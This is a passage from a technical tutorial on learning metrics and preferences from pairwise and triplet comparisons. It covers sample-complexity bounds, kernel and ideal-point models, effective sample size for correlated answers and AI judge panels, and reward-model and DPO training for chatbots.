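This guarantee holds for any pattern of flip rates, but recovering the positions requires a known link function. Maximum likelihood then estimates the gaps between squared distances. As with a linear metric, these gaps don't determine the average squared distance, but the low rank of D does. Let C be D with this average subtracted from every off-diagonal entry. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak prove that if m is greater than d + 2, the second-largest eigenvalue of C equals that average.

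For example, four items at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line have squared distances of 1, 4, 9, 1, 4 and 1, which average 3.33. The eigenvalues of C are 6, 3.33, −2.67 and −6.67, and the second equals that average. The two match because a matrix of squared distances has exactly one positive eigenvalue and, with this many items, at least one eigenvalue of zero. Its second-largest eigenvalue is therefore zero, and subtracting a constant from the off-diagonal entries raises that eigenvalue by the same constant.

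Once D is complete, subtracting its row and column averages, adding back the overall average and multiplying by −½ gives G. The d largest eigenvalues of G and their eigenvectors give the coordinates. Rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole map doesn't change any distances, so the answers cannot determine its orientation. The estimate converges to the true G as the number of answers grows, but the paper doesn't establish how fast.

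In simulations with 64 items, a nuclear-norm limit shrank the eigenvalues that should have stayed large, which pulls the items towards the centre. One remedy is to keep the d main directions and refit only their eigenvalues. Another is to drop all but the d largest eigenvalues after every gradient step. The two gave almost identical results, and the second also matched the popular method of adjusting the coordinates directly while running about ten times as fast.

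### What geometry saves

The count d × m assumes that the distance is Euclidean and that the learner is allowed some mistakes. *Boosting for Comparison-Based Learning* (Perrot and von Luxburg, 2018) cites a result that, without stronger assumptions about the distance, recovering an embedding exactly from randomly chosen triplets can take on the order of m³ answers, which is nearly all the possible triplets. As in sorting with random pairs, a direct comparison may be the only way to learn which of two neighbouring distances is smaller.

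Answering most new questions correctly takes far fewer triplets. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning* (Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues, 2023) proves that on the order of m² triplets are enough for any symmetric distance, and that no method can do better in the worst case. Contrastive learning trains a model to place an item nearer to a similar item than to a dissimilar one, often using triplets generated by software rather than human raters.

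Their results use the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of questions for which the class of models can produce every possible pattern of answers. The number of answers needed for a given error rate is roughly proportional to it. For arbitrary distances among m items, the VC dimension is of order m². The upper bound comes from a graph with a node for each pair of items and an edge for each triplet, joining the two distances that the triplet compares. If the edges form a loop, some pattern of answers would require each distance to be smaller than the next all the way around, which is impossible. A set of questions that allows every pattern therefore has no loops, so it has fewer edges than nodes, and the VC dimension is below m(m − 1)/2.

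For Euclidean distances in d dimensions the count falls to md, or m² if that is smaller. Each answer depends on whether a quadratic polynomial in the md coordinates is positive or negative. A theorem from algebraic geometry limits n such polynomials to at most

(8e·n / (md))^(md)

combinations of signs, where e is 2.718. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns of answers, which is more than this limit once n reaches 8md. Some patterns are then impossible, so the VC dimension is below 8md.

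The table applies these results to 1,000 items, with constants and logarithms omitted.

| Assumption about the distance | Goal | Triplets needed | With 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Every triplet right | m³ | Nearly all 500 million |
| Symmetric | Fixed error rate | m² | 1 million |
| Euclidean, d = 10 | Fixed error rate | md | 10,000 |
| Euclidean, one distance at least 1.5 times the other | Fixed error rate | m/α², with α = 0.5 | 4,000 |

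The last row comes from *Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that in every question one candidate is at least 1 + α times as far from the reference item as the other. The bound then doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, d. The proof projects the items onto a random line. If an embedding satisfies every answer with this margin, projecting onto some line preserves slightly more than half of the answers, by an amount proportional to α, whatever d is. But with many more than m/α² triplets, there is a pattern of answers that no arrangement on a line can match that well, so no embedding can satisfy that pattern with the margin.

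A margin of 10% gives a count of 100m, which is lower than md only when d is above 100. The assumption also excludes close questions, on which human raters are probably least reliable.

Halving the error rate takes about twice as many triplets if some embedding fits every answer. With human raters, noise usually rules out such an embedding, and halving the excess error then takes about four times as many. In experiments with image datasets by Alon and colleagues, the theory predicted well, up to a constant factor, how the error rate of neural networks depended on the number of triplets. Alon and colleagues also suggest that if the items fall into a few known clusters, a developer can embed the clusters instead and replace m with the number of clusters.

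*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) uses ordinal embedding to map which concepts language models judge to be similar. It cites the 2016 paper for the claim that d·m·ln m triplets are both sufficient and necessary. That paper only conjectures that this many are necessary, and the later results show that the logarithm is not needed for a fixed error rate.

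All the counts in the 2023 and 2026 papers assume that the learner can find a good embedding. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, it is hard to find an embedding that does noticeably better than guessing, even when some embedding satisfies nearly all the answers. In the paper's construction, every triplet has the same reference item, so the task is to order the other items by distance from it. Worst cases may be rare in practice, since Arvanitakis and colleagues cite a survey in which popular methods usually fit almost all of their training triplets.

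A developer who only wants to sort items into categories does not need to embed them first. Perrot and von Luxburg considered embedding methods too slow for more than about 1,000 items. Their method, TripletBoost, picks pairs of labelled items and, for each pair, divides the other items by which of the two they are closer to. Each division is a weak classifier that abstains on items for which the triplet is missing, and TripletBoost combines many of these classifiers by weighted vote.

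### Distances that are nonlinear in the features

Sometimes the items have good features, but no linear metric fits the answers. For example, people might notice how rich a dish is only if it is a soup. Their judgments then depend on the product of broth and richness, which reweighting the two features cannot reproduce. Adding the product as a third feature makes the problem linear again. A kernel automates this step: it is a function k(x, x') that gives the inner product of two items' expanded feature vectors without computing the vectors. The kernel (xᵀx')² covers all products of two features, while the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x'‖²/(2σ²)), corresponds to infinitely many features.

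Tatli and colleagues learn a Mahalanobis metric on the expanded features. If φ(x) is the expanded vector, the squared distance is

‖Lφ(x) − Lφ(x')‖²,

where L is a linear map to be learned. The space that contains φ(x) is called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. L may have infinitely many entries, but n triplets involve at most N = 3n items. The training loss depends only on what L does to combinations of those items' vectors. Removing the rest of L leaves the loss unchanged and can't increase its norm, so the learner can ignore it.

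Kernel principal component analysis then gives each item N coordinates. The learner computes the N × N matrix of kernel values between items, centres it and finds its eigenvectors. An item's coordinates are weighted sums of its kernel values with the N training items, with weights from the eigenvectors. The same calculation gives coordinates to a new item. The learner then solves the convex problem of the previous section, with an N × N matrix M in place of L. A thousand triplets that share no items give N = 3,000, so M has 4.5 million distinct entries. To save computation, the researchers approximate the kernel matrix using 500 sampled items.

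Their first theorem limits the Frobenius norm of LᵀL to λ. If the loss has slope at most α and no expanded vector is longer than B, then with probability at least 1 − δ the excess surrogate risk within this class is at most

4αB²λ√(6/n) + 12αB²λ√(2·ln(2/δ) / n).

The number of features does not appear, which is why the bound can cover infinitely many. With α = 1, B = 1, λ = 10 and 95% confidence, the two terms are 98/√n and 326/√n. An excess risk of 0.1 therefore requires √n = 4,240, or about 18 million triplets. Most of this comes from the second term, which allows for an unlucky sample. The first term alone would require about 960,000. (The proof bounds one squared norm by 6 when it can reach 16, and the largest gap by 60 when it cannot exceed 40. Correcting both gives about 14 million.)

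The second theorem limits the nuclear norm instead, and with the same numbers it requires about 88 million triplets. But every map that satisfies the nuclear-norm limit also satisfies the Frobenius limit, and the first theorem's proof applies to any subset of the maps that satisfy the Frobenius limit. So 18 million triplets are enough under either limit, and the second theorem gives no reason to prefer the nuclear norm.

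In the researchers' noise-free simulations, 1,000 to 5,000 triplets were enough for 70% accuracy. That is thousands of times fewer than 18 million, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the theorem covers the worst possible distribution of items and noise, and 70% is a modest target when a perfect model would score 100%.

Another simulation places items along a spiral and measures the true distance between them along the curve. Points on neighbouring turns are close in a straight line but far apart along the spiral. A linear metric can only stretch or squash the plane, so it can't unroll the spiral to match these distances. With about 1% of the answers flipped, the polynomial, Gaussian and Laplacian kernels all predicted new triplets better than the linear kernel.

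Food-100 contains human answers about 100 dishes. The researchers took features from AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and compressed them to two dimensions before fitting any distance. The Gaussian kernel gave the highest accuracy on the test triplets, but this is only weak evidence that people's judgments of food are nonlinear. With two-dimensional features, the linear metric had only three numbers to adjust, and a linear metric on the original features might have done as well. The paper also reports the best accuracy from a search over kernel settings, which may favour kernels that have settings to tune.

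A kernel is worth trying when a linear metric on good features has an error well above the noise floor and more triplets don't reduce it. You can't tell from the theory which kernel suits a dataset, so Tatli and colleagues recommend choosing one by cross-validation.

### Raters who share a distance but want different things

People may agree that two colours look alike and still disagree about which is nicer. The ideal-point model represents this with a metric M that all raters share and a separate ideal point u for each rater. If the aim is to predict individual preferences, a learner can fit both M and u from paired comparisons, without triplets. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, did this for a single rater by alternating between estimating the metric and the ideal point. Their method worked in experiments but had no guarantees.

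Canal and colleagues extended the idea to many raters and made the problem convex. For a rater with ideal point u, the gap for a pair (i, j) is

x_jᵀMx_j − x_iᵀMx_i + 2uᵀM(x_i − x_j).

The last term is difficult because it multiplies two unknowns, M and u. Substituting an unknown vector v = −2Mu turns the term into vᵀ(x_j − x_i), so the gap is linear in M and v together. For the coffee drinker whose ideal is two spoons of sugar, M = 1 gives v = −4. The gap between one spoon and four is then 16 − 1 − 4 × 3 = 3, as before. After fitting, the learner recovers u as −½M⁻¹v, provided M has an inverse.

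With p features, the metric has p(p + 1)/2 unknown numbers, and each of the K raters adds p more. Even if raters could report the exact size of every gap, they would have to answer at least one question per unknown number. The table shows this minimum for 100 features.

| Raters | Unknown numbers | Minimum average answers per rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,150 | 5,150 |
| 10 | 6,050 | 605 |
| 100 | 15,050 | 150.5 |
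| 1,000 | 105,050 | 105.05 |

With a thousand raters, each rater gives on average only about five answers towards the metric, plus 100 to locate their own ideal point. If the answers are noisy two-way choices, the number needed from each rater to reach a fixed excess risk grows like p + p²/K, up to logarithmic factors. Recovering the metric and all the ideal points exactly also takes at least 5,151 different items, which could be harder to obtain than the answers.

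A low-rank metric requires even fewer answers. If M has rank r, only r combinations of features affect a rater's choices, and the number of answers per rater grows like r + rp/K. The proof requires the number of raters to grow at least like p², though the researchers believe that growth like p would be enough. In simulations with rank 1, the most accurate method limited the nuclear norm of the matrix formed by placing M and all the vectors v side by side, which encourages them to share a few dimensions. Limiting only M's nuclear norm predicted answers less well.

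In the study of 48 people's colour preferences, one metric shared by everyone predicted slightly better than a separate metric for each person when there were fewer than about 20 pairs per person. With many pairs, separate metrics did better, which suggests that people do not weigh colour features in exactly the same way. Colours had only three features, so each personal metric added only six parameters, and sharing could not reduce the number of parameters much. The shared metric depended mostly on lightness.

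### When each rater answers only a few questions

Few people will answer 105 questions, and in general, adding raters doesn't make up for asking each one fewer. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) shows that if each rater compares at most p pairs of items in general position, the answers give no information about M, even with infinitely many raters who report exact gaps.

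The coffee example shows why. Sugar is the only feature, so p is 1. Suppose a rater answers one question and reports a gap of 3 between one spoon and four. Both M = 1 with an ideal of 2 spoons and M = 5 with an ideal of 2.4 spoons fit this answer, and every other positive M has an ideal point that fits. Each new rater who answers one question adds one equation and one unknown, their own ideal point, so M remains undetermined.

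The low-rank results don't contradict this, because the low-rank assumption restricts where the ideal points can effectively lie. That assumption and the answers together rule out the other metrics.

The metric can also be learned from few answers per rater when the items fall into groups that each vary in only a few dimensions, such as cups of coffee that differ only in sugar and others that differ only in milk. Within a group whose items vary in s dimensions, a rater chooses as if their ideal point also lay in those dimensions, so slightly more than s answers per rater can be enough to learn the metric within that group. Wang, So and Vinayak fit each group separately, using different raters if necessary, and combine the results into a full M by least squares. If the items in every group vary along a single line, the learner needs at least p(p + 1)/2 lines in different directions, because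 each line supplies one number.

Simulations with 10 features used 80 lines, above the minimum of 55, and gave good estimates with as few as two noisy answers per rater. The total number of answers was still large. One version, with 60 raters per line and four answers per rater, used 19,200 answers to estimate 55 numbers. The method also tolerated items that lay slightly off their lines, but could fail when they lay far off.

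For noisy answers, the bound on the squared error within a group levels off at about √(s/a) as the number of raters grows, where a is the number of answers per rater. Each rater's ideal point remains uncertain, and this can bias the shared metric however many raters there are.

This problem is extreme for personalised chatbots, because language models represent replies with thousands of features and most users give little feedback. PAL, the method of Chen and colleagues, learns a mapping from these features to a smaller space, so it doesn't have to locate every user in the full one. It also lets the ideal point depend on the prompt. In one version, the score is the inner product of the mapped reply and the ideal point, so it depends on the angle between them instead of their squared distance.

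*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes PAL as combining this shared space with rewards for individuals or subgroups, and as adapting to new users from a few answers. The use of mixtures helps explain why a few answers can be enough. If every user's ideal point is a weighted average of five shared ones, a new user adds only four unknown numbers, compared with 4,096 for an unrestricted point in the feature space of Llama 3.1 8B. If no weighted average of the shared points describes a user's tastes well, that user will get a poor model however much feedback they give.

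The users in the training data also have to be varied enough. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies when differences between users reveal the shared features that matter for choosing each person's best reply. For example, if nobody in the training data cares whether a reply is formal, the model can't learn to represent formality from their comparisons, and it will choose replies poorly for a later user who does care.

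## Checking whether the answers are independent

The sample sizes in the previous sections assume that the answers are independent, which is seldom true of real comparison data. For example, 5,000 answers from forty people about a few hundred prompts may supply much less information than 5,000 answers from different people, each about a different prompt. A developer who ignores this will report error bars that are too narrow and may overestimate how well the model handles new prompts.

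### Independent questions and independent labels

The theorems assume that the questions are independent draws from the same distribution as new questions. They also assume that the labels are independent once the questions are fixed, so that knowing one answer doesn't help predict another.

A generalisation proof has to show that a model's average loss on the training answers, R̂, is close to its expected loss on new ones, R. Let R̄ be the model's loss on the training questions, averaged over all the answers that raters might have given. Then

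R̂ − R = (R̂ − R̄) + (R̄ − R).

The first bracket is the random variation in the answers, which shrinks like 1/√n if the answers are independent. The second comes from the random choice of questions and shrinks at the same rate if the questions are independent.

The proof must also cover every model in the class at once, which is why the proof for linear metrics replaced answers with coin tosses. To justify the coin tosses, we imagine a second dataset of the same size and randomly swap answered questions between the two. A swap leaves the probabilities unchanged only if each answered question is independent of the rest. If every prompt comes with ten pairs, swapping one pair produces a dataset with nine pairs about one prompt and one pair about another, which could never occur in practice.

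Some results need only independent labels. The bound by Zhu and colleagues for linear scores treats the questions as fixed, so it allows any pairs chosen before the answers are collected, but it covers only gaps like those in the training data.

| Pattern in the data | Independent questions | Independent labels |
|---|---|---|
| One rater answers many questions | Unaffected | Fails if raters have different habits |
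| One item appears in many pairs | Fails if the model must handle new items | Unaffected |
| All pairs come from one ranking | Fails | Fails |
| Raters share instructions, or one AI judge labels everything | Unaffected | Depends on whose answers the model should predict |

If a rater always favours long replies, a few of their answers help predict the rest, so the answers are not independent. Reusing items is harmless when new questions concern the same items, as in the theorem by Jain and colleagues. But if new questions concern other photographs, a thousand pairs made from 50 photographs still give the learner only 50 examples. Pairs taken from a ranking share items, and their answers are also dependent, because a rater who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C.

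Shared instructions and AI judges are less obvious cases. An AI judge with no randomness always gives the same answer to the same question, so its labels contain no noise and the theorems apply fully to predicting its answers. The theorems don't guarantee anything about predicting people's answers, because the judge may repeat the same mistake on thousands of questions.

### How many independent answers a dataset is worth

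Suppose that n answers fall into equal groups of m, such as all the pairs from one prompt. The developer wants the average of some quantity, such as the model's error on each answer. If this quantity has variance v, a correlation of ρ between answers in the same group and no correlation between groups, its average has variance

(v/n)(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Independent answers would give v/n, so the effective sample size is

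n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For example, 2,000 prompts with five replies each give ten pairs per prompt, or 20,000 pairs. If pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 20,000 pairs give only as much information as 20,000/3.7, or about 5,400, independent pairs. If a model errs on 25% of them, the 95% margin of error is 1.2 percentage points, about twice the 0.6 points that 20,000 independent pairs would give.

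Collecting more replies per prompt adds little information. Ten replies per prompt would give 90,000 pairs, equivalent to about 6,300 independent pairs, and no number of replies could raise this above 2,000/0.3, or about 6,700. Doubling the number of prompts instead would give the equivalent of 10,800 independent pairs.

The correlations within a group can differ if ρ is their average and the answers have similar variances. When groups differ in size, m should be Σm²/Σm, which gives large groups more weight. The formula fails if the groups are correlated with each other, for example because the same raters work on many prompts. ρ also depends on what the developer is averaging. If two models fail on the same hard prompts, the difference between their error rates can have a much smaller ρ than either error rate.

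Using the effective sample size in a generalisation theorem is an approximation. A safer method is to treat each prompt as one observation whose loss is the average over its pairs. If the prompts are independent, the standard theorems then hold with n = 2,000.

### Panels of AI judges

The same formula estimates how many independent votes a panel of AI judges is worth. Each group is now a single question, and m is the number of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models on whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority of 100 human answers as correct. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used pairs of chatbot replies with trusted labels, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used product labels for online shops.

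| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Kohli's panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

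Raters' errors can be correlated even if their labels are independent for any given question. Suppose that half of the questions are so easy that nobody errs, and that raters toss independent coins on the other half. Their errors then have a correlation of 1/3, because they all occur on the hard questions. Kohli checked for this by shuffling each judge's errors among questions on which humans disagreed about equally often. The correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for humans explains little of it, though some questions may be hard only for AI.

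A panel with more effective votes isn't always more accurate. The three frontier models in the table, which came from different companies, averaged 92% accuracy, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Adding eight other judges raised the effective votes to 3.8 but lowered the majority vote's accuracy to 91.5%.

The effective number of votes matters more for significance tests. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs from one category and had ten judges vote on each. A test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of these samples, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as one observation.

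It is unclear how much variety in the judges helps. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, which suggests that a new family adds more than a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference, 0.44 against 0.39.

### Guarantees for pairs that share items or prompts

In *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021) prove a guarantee for randomly chosen pairs that share items. They note that two earlier analyses used bounds that require each item to appear in only one pair. In their model, scores are weighted sums of features. Their method multiplies each pair's feature difference by its label, averages the results and corrects for correlations between features. If the features are normally distributed, this recovers the weights up to a common factor.

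The proof regroups the sum by item. It then bounds the errors that come from having few items, few opponents per item, uneven numbers of comparisons and noisy labels. Ignoring logarithms and the spread of the features, an error of at most ε in the weights requires about

d/ε² items and dN/ε² comparisons,

where N is the number of items. The number of comparisons is probably too pessimistic. In simulations with 2,500 items, the error hardly fell after about 20,000 comparisons, out of 3.1 million possible pairs.

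That plateau comes partly from the method, which requires the sampled items to be roughly normally distributed. Maximum likelihood with the correct link function doesn't require this. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound under which its error keeps falling as raters answer more questions about the same items, provided that those items vary in every relevant direction. Reusing items is riskier when the model is wrong, because the approximation that fits these items best may not be the best for new ones.

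Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study replies grouped by prompt. Their data are numerical ratings, not comparisons, with P prompts and a rated replies to each. A rating is the sum of a part that the model can learn, a part b that depends only on the prompt, and independent noise of variance σ². The researchers compare fitting the ratings directly with fitting the differences between ratings for the same prompt. For a finite class of models with outputs no larger than F and ratings no larger than R, their bounds on the squared error are, without constants and logarithms,

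direct: misfit + (F² + FR)/P + σ²/(Pa)

differences: F²/P + (σ² + FR)/(Pa).

The misfit is the squared error of the best model in the class. The noise term shrinks with the total number of ratings, but the F² term shrinks only with the number of prompts. Going from 5 to 50 replies per prompt would therefore cut the noise term to a tenth and leave the F² term unchanged. For linear scores that fit the ratings exactly, the main error term is of order σ²d/(Pa), so each rating counts as an independent sample once there are enough varied prompts.

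Taking differences helps when b is large. For example, raters might score every answer to a maths prompt two points lower than every answer to a cooking prompt. A direct fit may distort the weights to account for this offset, but the offset cancels when we subtract the scores of two answers to the same prompt.

However, fitting to differences discards information from across prompts. Suppose only one prompt in fifty has both polite and rude replies. A direct fit can compare polite replies to one prompt with rude replies to another, but a fit to differences uses only the prompts that have both, so its estimate of the effect of politeness varies more. In the researchers' simulations, direct fitting did better when b was zero, and fitting to differences did better as b grew.

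They also tested both methods on chatbot replies, using ratings from three reward models. Using differences led to better choices of reply with all three models once each prompt had at least 64 rated replies, far more than people are likely to rate.

Comparisons are already differences, so b cancels before fitting. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off exists for the logistic loss. Like Kadıoğlu and colleagues, they assume independent labels, so neither result covers raters with their own habits.

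### Rankings split into pairs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how InstructGPT's developers collected comparisons faster by asking raters to rank four to nine replies at a time. A ranking of K replies gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 36 for nine replies. When the developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. In a ranking of nine replies, each reply appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on the same text eight times.

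To fix this, they processed all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged their losses. The reward model then stopped overfitting, and its validation accuracy improved greatly. It also trained faster, because it had to process each reply only once. Lambert adds that averaging prevents prompts with many replies from dominating. Without it, a prompt with nine replies would count six times as much as one with four. Averaging changes how the model trains but doesn't add information to the pairs.

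Zhu and colleagues analyse splitting rankings into pairs under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. The rater picks a reply as best with probability proportional to e^s, where s is its score, then picks the best of the rest in the same way until all are ranked. The comparison between any two replies then follows Bradley-Terry, so minimising the logistic loss on the pairs still converges to the right scores. The error bound depends on the number of rankings, not the number of pairs. With enough data, maximising the probability of the whole ranking is more efficient.

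A short calculation shows how much this matters when the K replies are equally good. For estimating score gaps, one ranking is worth

[K(K − 1)/2] × 3/(K + 1)

independent pairs. The ten pairs from five replies are worth 5, and the 36 pairs from nine replies are worth 10.8. Splitting loses little compared with using the whole ranking, since it raises the variance by about 9% for five replies and 14% for nine. It is therefore a reasonable default, as long as the error bars don't count the pairs as independent.

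By this calculation, 2,000 rankings of five replies carry as much information as 10,000 independent pairs. The earlier figure of 5,400 assumed a higher correlation, which could arise if raters sometimes misread a prompt and misjudge all of its pairs.

### Repairs, starting with the test set

If pairs from one prompt are in both the training and the test data, a model can do well by memorizing replies. The developer should assign all pairs from a prompt to either the training or the test data. When items recur across questions, the test should use only questions whose items are all absent from the training data, unlike the Food-100 test, which mixed new and old dishes.

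Whether a reward model works for new raters needs a separate check. InstructGPT's developers divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the new raters' preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training data. The drop would probably be larger for raters from outside the project, because all of InstructGPT's raters had passed the same screening test, followed the same instructions and used a shared chat room.

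Holding out prompts and raters at the same time wastes many answers. If 20% of each are held out and raters are spread evenly over the prompts, only 4% of the answers have both a new prompt and a new rater, and 32% can't be used for either training or testing. Holding out prompts in one test and raters in another wastes fewer answers.

The developer can calculate error bars without guessing ρ by resampling whole groups. With 2,000 test prompts, this means drawing 2,000 prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the pairs for each drawn prompt and recalculating the error rate. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. If raters differ a lot, the developer should also resample raters, though with only 40 of them the interval will be rough.

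The next fix is to model the raters. The probability of an answer can be σ(a·g), where g is the gap and a measures how careful the rater is. A rater who clicks at random has a = 0. Another option is to add a term to the gap for each rater's preference for length.

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews models in which each rater's score for an item is the item's average score plus a random deviation specific to that rater. Two answers from one rater are then correlated if they share an item. In the main example, 303 students compared all 15 pairs of six universities. Allowing for this dependence did not change the order of the universities, but it made the standard errors 1.4 to 1.8 times as large relative to the scores.

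These models are slow to fit when there are many items. It is easier to keep the ordinary fit and correct only its standard errors. To do this, the developer sums the gradient of the loss over each rater's answers and treats each sum as a single observation.

Modelling raters doesn't remove mistakes they share. The Dawid-Skene method, for example, jointly estimates the true answers and each rater's error rates, but it assumes that raters err independently given the true answer. On Kohli's main dataset, it was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote.

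Any remaining budget should go to new prompts before more pairs for old ones. If preparing a new prompt costs as much as c answers, the effective sample size per unit of cost is highest with about

√(c(1 − ρ)/ρ)

pairs per prompt. With c = 4 and ρ = 0.3, that is three pairs.

### Symptoms, and mistakes that more answers do not remove

A model that does much better on a random test split than on new prompts has probably memorised prompts or replies. Validation loss that rises during the first pass through the data suggests the same problem. If adding the rater's identity as an input improves the model's predictions on new questions, the raters have different habits. If the developer has trusted answers, they can also look for questions that every rater gets wrong. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than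 one such question.

A bias shared by all raters may cause none of these symptoms. Suppose that careful raters would prefer a concise reply 60% of the time, but unclear instructions lower this to 45%. With 100 answers, the concise reply wins a majority about 13% of the time. With 10,000, it almost never does, and resampling produces a narrow interval around the wrong value. Testing on new raters doesn't reveal the bias if they read the same instructions.

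To find such a bias, the developer needs answers from outside the process, such as experts' judgments or known correct answers. If the raters' majority disagrees with experts on 15% of 400 randomly chosen questions, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. The developer can then check whether the disagreements share a pattern, such as raters preferring the longer reply.

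## Training and checking a reward model for a language model

Developers train chatbots to earn high scores from a reward model, so it has to judge replies unlike any that raters compared.

### A training run, step by step

The developer starts with prompts like those the chatbot will receive, samples two or more replies to each, and has people or an AI judge pick the better reply in every pair. For *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) took 1,000 prompts from Arena 140K, a public collection of people's questions to chatbots, and sampled 600 replies to each from a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They divided these into 300 pairs per prompt, using each reply once. An existing reward model with 70 billion parameters then picked the better reply in each of the 300,000 pairs.

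A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. A language model converts text into a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to predict the next token. The developer replaces the layer that makes this prediction with a single weighted sum of the features, which is the score. Lambert notes that the features usually come from the last token of the reply, because the model processes text from left to right and only the last token's features are computed from the whole text.

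For each pair, the model scores the prompt once with the winning reply and once with the losing one. Training minimises the average logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the first score minus the second. Aouad and colleagues trained all the weights of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used 600 pairs per update and made one pass through the data, which took 500 updates. They chose the learning rate by comparing the loss on 512 pairs from 64 other prompts.

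The most common practice is to train a reward model on the data only once, according to Lambert, because with more passes it may memorise the data. But Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that a second pass can help. They picked the best reward model for each of 18 combinations of starting model and training data, and eight of those models had gone through the data twice. The starting model also mattered. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 judged maths better than ones built on Llama models ten times as large.

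Developers now use reward models for only part of a chatbot's training. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on two NVIDIA models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that developers can check maths answers with fixed rules and code by running it, while reward models score general helpfulness and creative writing. They trained their models against a reward model first, then on maths and code. The first stage made replies less wordy and improved reasoning.

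In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play video games and control simulated robots using people's comparisons of short clips. Liu and colleagues credit Ziegler and colleagues (2019) with giving a language model a scalar output so that it could serve as a reward model. Other researchers soon applied learning from comparisons to summaries. In 2022, InstructGPT established the usual sequence of fine-tuning the chatbot on human-written replies, fitting a reward model and training the chatbot against it.

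### Direct preference optimisation minimises the same loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. To see why this is possible, start with what a developer normally does after fitting a reward r. Let π(y) be the chatbot's probability of writing reply y to a given prompt, also called its policy, and let π_ref(y) be the same probability before this training. The developer maximises

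Σ π(y)·[r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

which is the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the old one. The penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. Now define

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

After this substitution, the objective is β ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

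The formula for r(y) also works in reverse: every policy is the best policy for some reward. DPO therefore writes the score in terms of the policy it is training. The two replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so β ln Z cancels from the gap. If y_w is the winning reply and y_l the losing one, the signed gap is

z = β ln(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β ln(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)),

and DPO minimises the average of ln(1 + e^(−z)). This is exactly the reward model's loss, with a log ratio of policies as the score.

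With β = 0.1, fitting a 75% preference requires z = ln 3, so the ratio of the winning reply's probability to the losing reply's must grow by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If the winning reply has 300 tokens and the losing reply's probability doesn't change, each winning token has to become only about 4% more likely on average.

The two methods can still produce different chatbots. A reward model can score new replies that the chatbot writes during training, while ordinary DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which chatbots trained with DPO, like those trained with a reward model, improved at first and then got worse as they moved away from their starting point.

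### Which assumptions of the theory hold

The bound by Zhu and colleagues for linear scores applies only if the developer trains just the last layer. Training is then a logistic regression, and its loss is convex in the weights. Developers usually train the whole network, which leaves the loss convex in the gap between the two replies' scores but not in the weights, so runs with different random starts can produce different models. These models may agree on the test pairs but disagree about unusual replies.

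Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound for nonlinear scores, but it contains a term that doesn't shrink however many comparisons raters make. Removing that term is an open problem. They do show that the true scores still minimise the expected logistic loss, even if nobody can guarantee that training finds them.

Generalisation theorems also require the developer to fix a class of models in advance, and the class must be small relative to the data. A network with billions of weights can fit almost any set of labels, so a bound based on the size of the class is useless. The starting weights, the learning rate and when training stops all affect what the network learns, and developers often adjust these after seeing results. The labels aren't fully independent either, since pairs share prompts and raters.

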